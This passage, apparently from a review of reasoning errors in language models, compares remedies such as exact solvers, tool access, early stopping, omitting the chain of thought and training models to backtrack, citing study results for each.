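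The benefit is much larger when the solver does all the difficult work. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that required rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models succeeded 17% to 42% of the time with a chain of thought and 76% to 94% with access to an exact search program. The remaining failures came from mistakes in formatting or copying information to and from the program. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one point. Guo and colleagues note that an exact solver gives the largest benefit one could expect, and that their results concern tasks with a single correct state to track.

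Other tools can introduce new anchors. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that giving Qwen3-8B direct access to tools without thinking raised its accuracy on GAIA, whose tasks require tools, from 4.8% to 15.2%, but lowered its accuracy on GPQA from 44.9% to 39.9%. The paper attributes the drop to search results overriding knowledge the model already had. A solver would not correct the library error either, because a program that compares a five-minute walk with the 30 minutes left would calculate correctly and still leave out the book.

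### Stopping early and leaving out the reasoning

Stopping a chain once its forced answers or a probe's predictions have settled can save tokens, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer. In the library example, the answer is stable from the first sentence, so stopping there gives the same wrong answer sooner. Stopping at the commitment boundary has the same limitation.

Stopping the reasoning early can improve accuracy only when further reasoning would have spoiled a right answer or prevented the model from answering. Gong and colleagues ended the thinking phase once the model had written "wait" a set number of times. This raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM, but made almost no difference on ToMBench. The study's limit on response length may again explain part of the gain on HiToM.

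Leaving out the chain of thought prevents the errors that the chain introduces and takes less compute. It makes sense for tasks where tests show no gain from reasoning, as with many of the common-sense questions that Sprague and colleagues tested. It doesn't correct a prior belief, and Omar would still get the wrong answer in 19 of 20 runs. Choosing a mode for each question would be better if a program could predict which one would succeed. On HiToM's hardest questions, picking the better of Qwen3-32B's two modes for each question would have given 146 right answers, compared with 107 from using thinking mode every time.

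### Training models to backtrack

Developers can also train a model to return to an earlier point in its reasoning when it makes a mistake. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies this method to models that answer questions about images. The model learns to add short, checkable statements to its reasoning, such as "count(red_objects) = 3". A separate system compares each statement with the image and the earlier statements. If it finds a contradiction, it deletes the reasoning back to the last consistent statement and has the model try again, up to three times. The training data include simulated errors that the model has to recover from.

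Later steps therefore cannot build on the deleted mistake. After the original models made a first error, every remaining step was also wrong in 65% of cases. The new method reduced this to 14% and took at most 18% more computation. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with training alone. The method can only catch errors that appear in a checkable statement, so it would miss a fact that the model never mentions.

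Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to test their guesses without being instructed to, using examples of the behaviour that their two instructions had produced. The trained models showed less confirmation bias and succeeded more often on a different discovery task, the Blicket test, where the goal is to work out which objects set off a machine. They also became better at correcting wrong solutions to mathematical problems.

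Training on correct solutions alone may not be enough. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions to their puzzles, and its accuracy on the longer puzzles rose by only 0.9 points. They attribute the small gain to a limit of the network's design, but they trained only one small model, and its training examples contained no mistakes to correct. None of these three studies tested its training on text-only common-sense questions, where a prior belief is hardest to correct by calculation.
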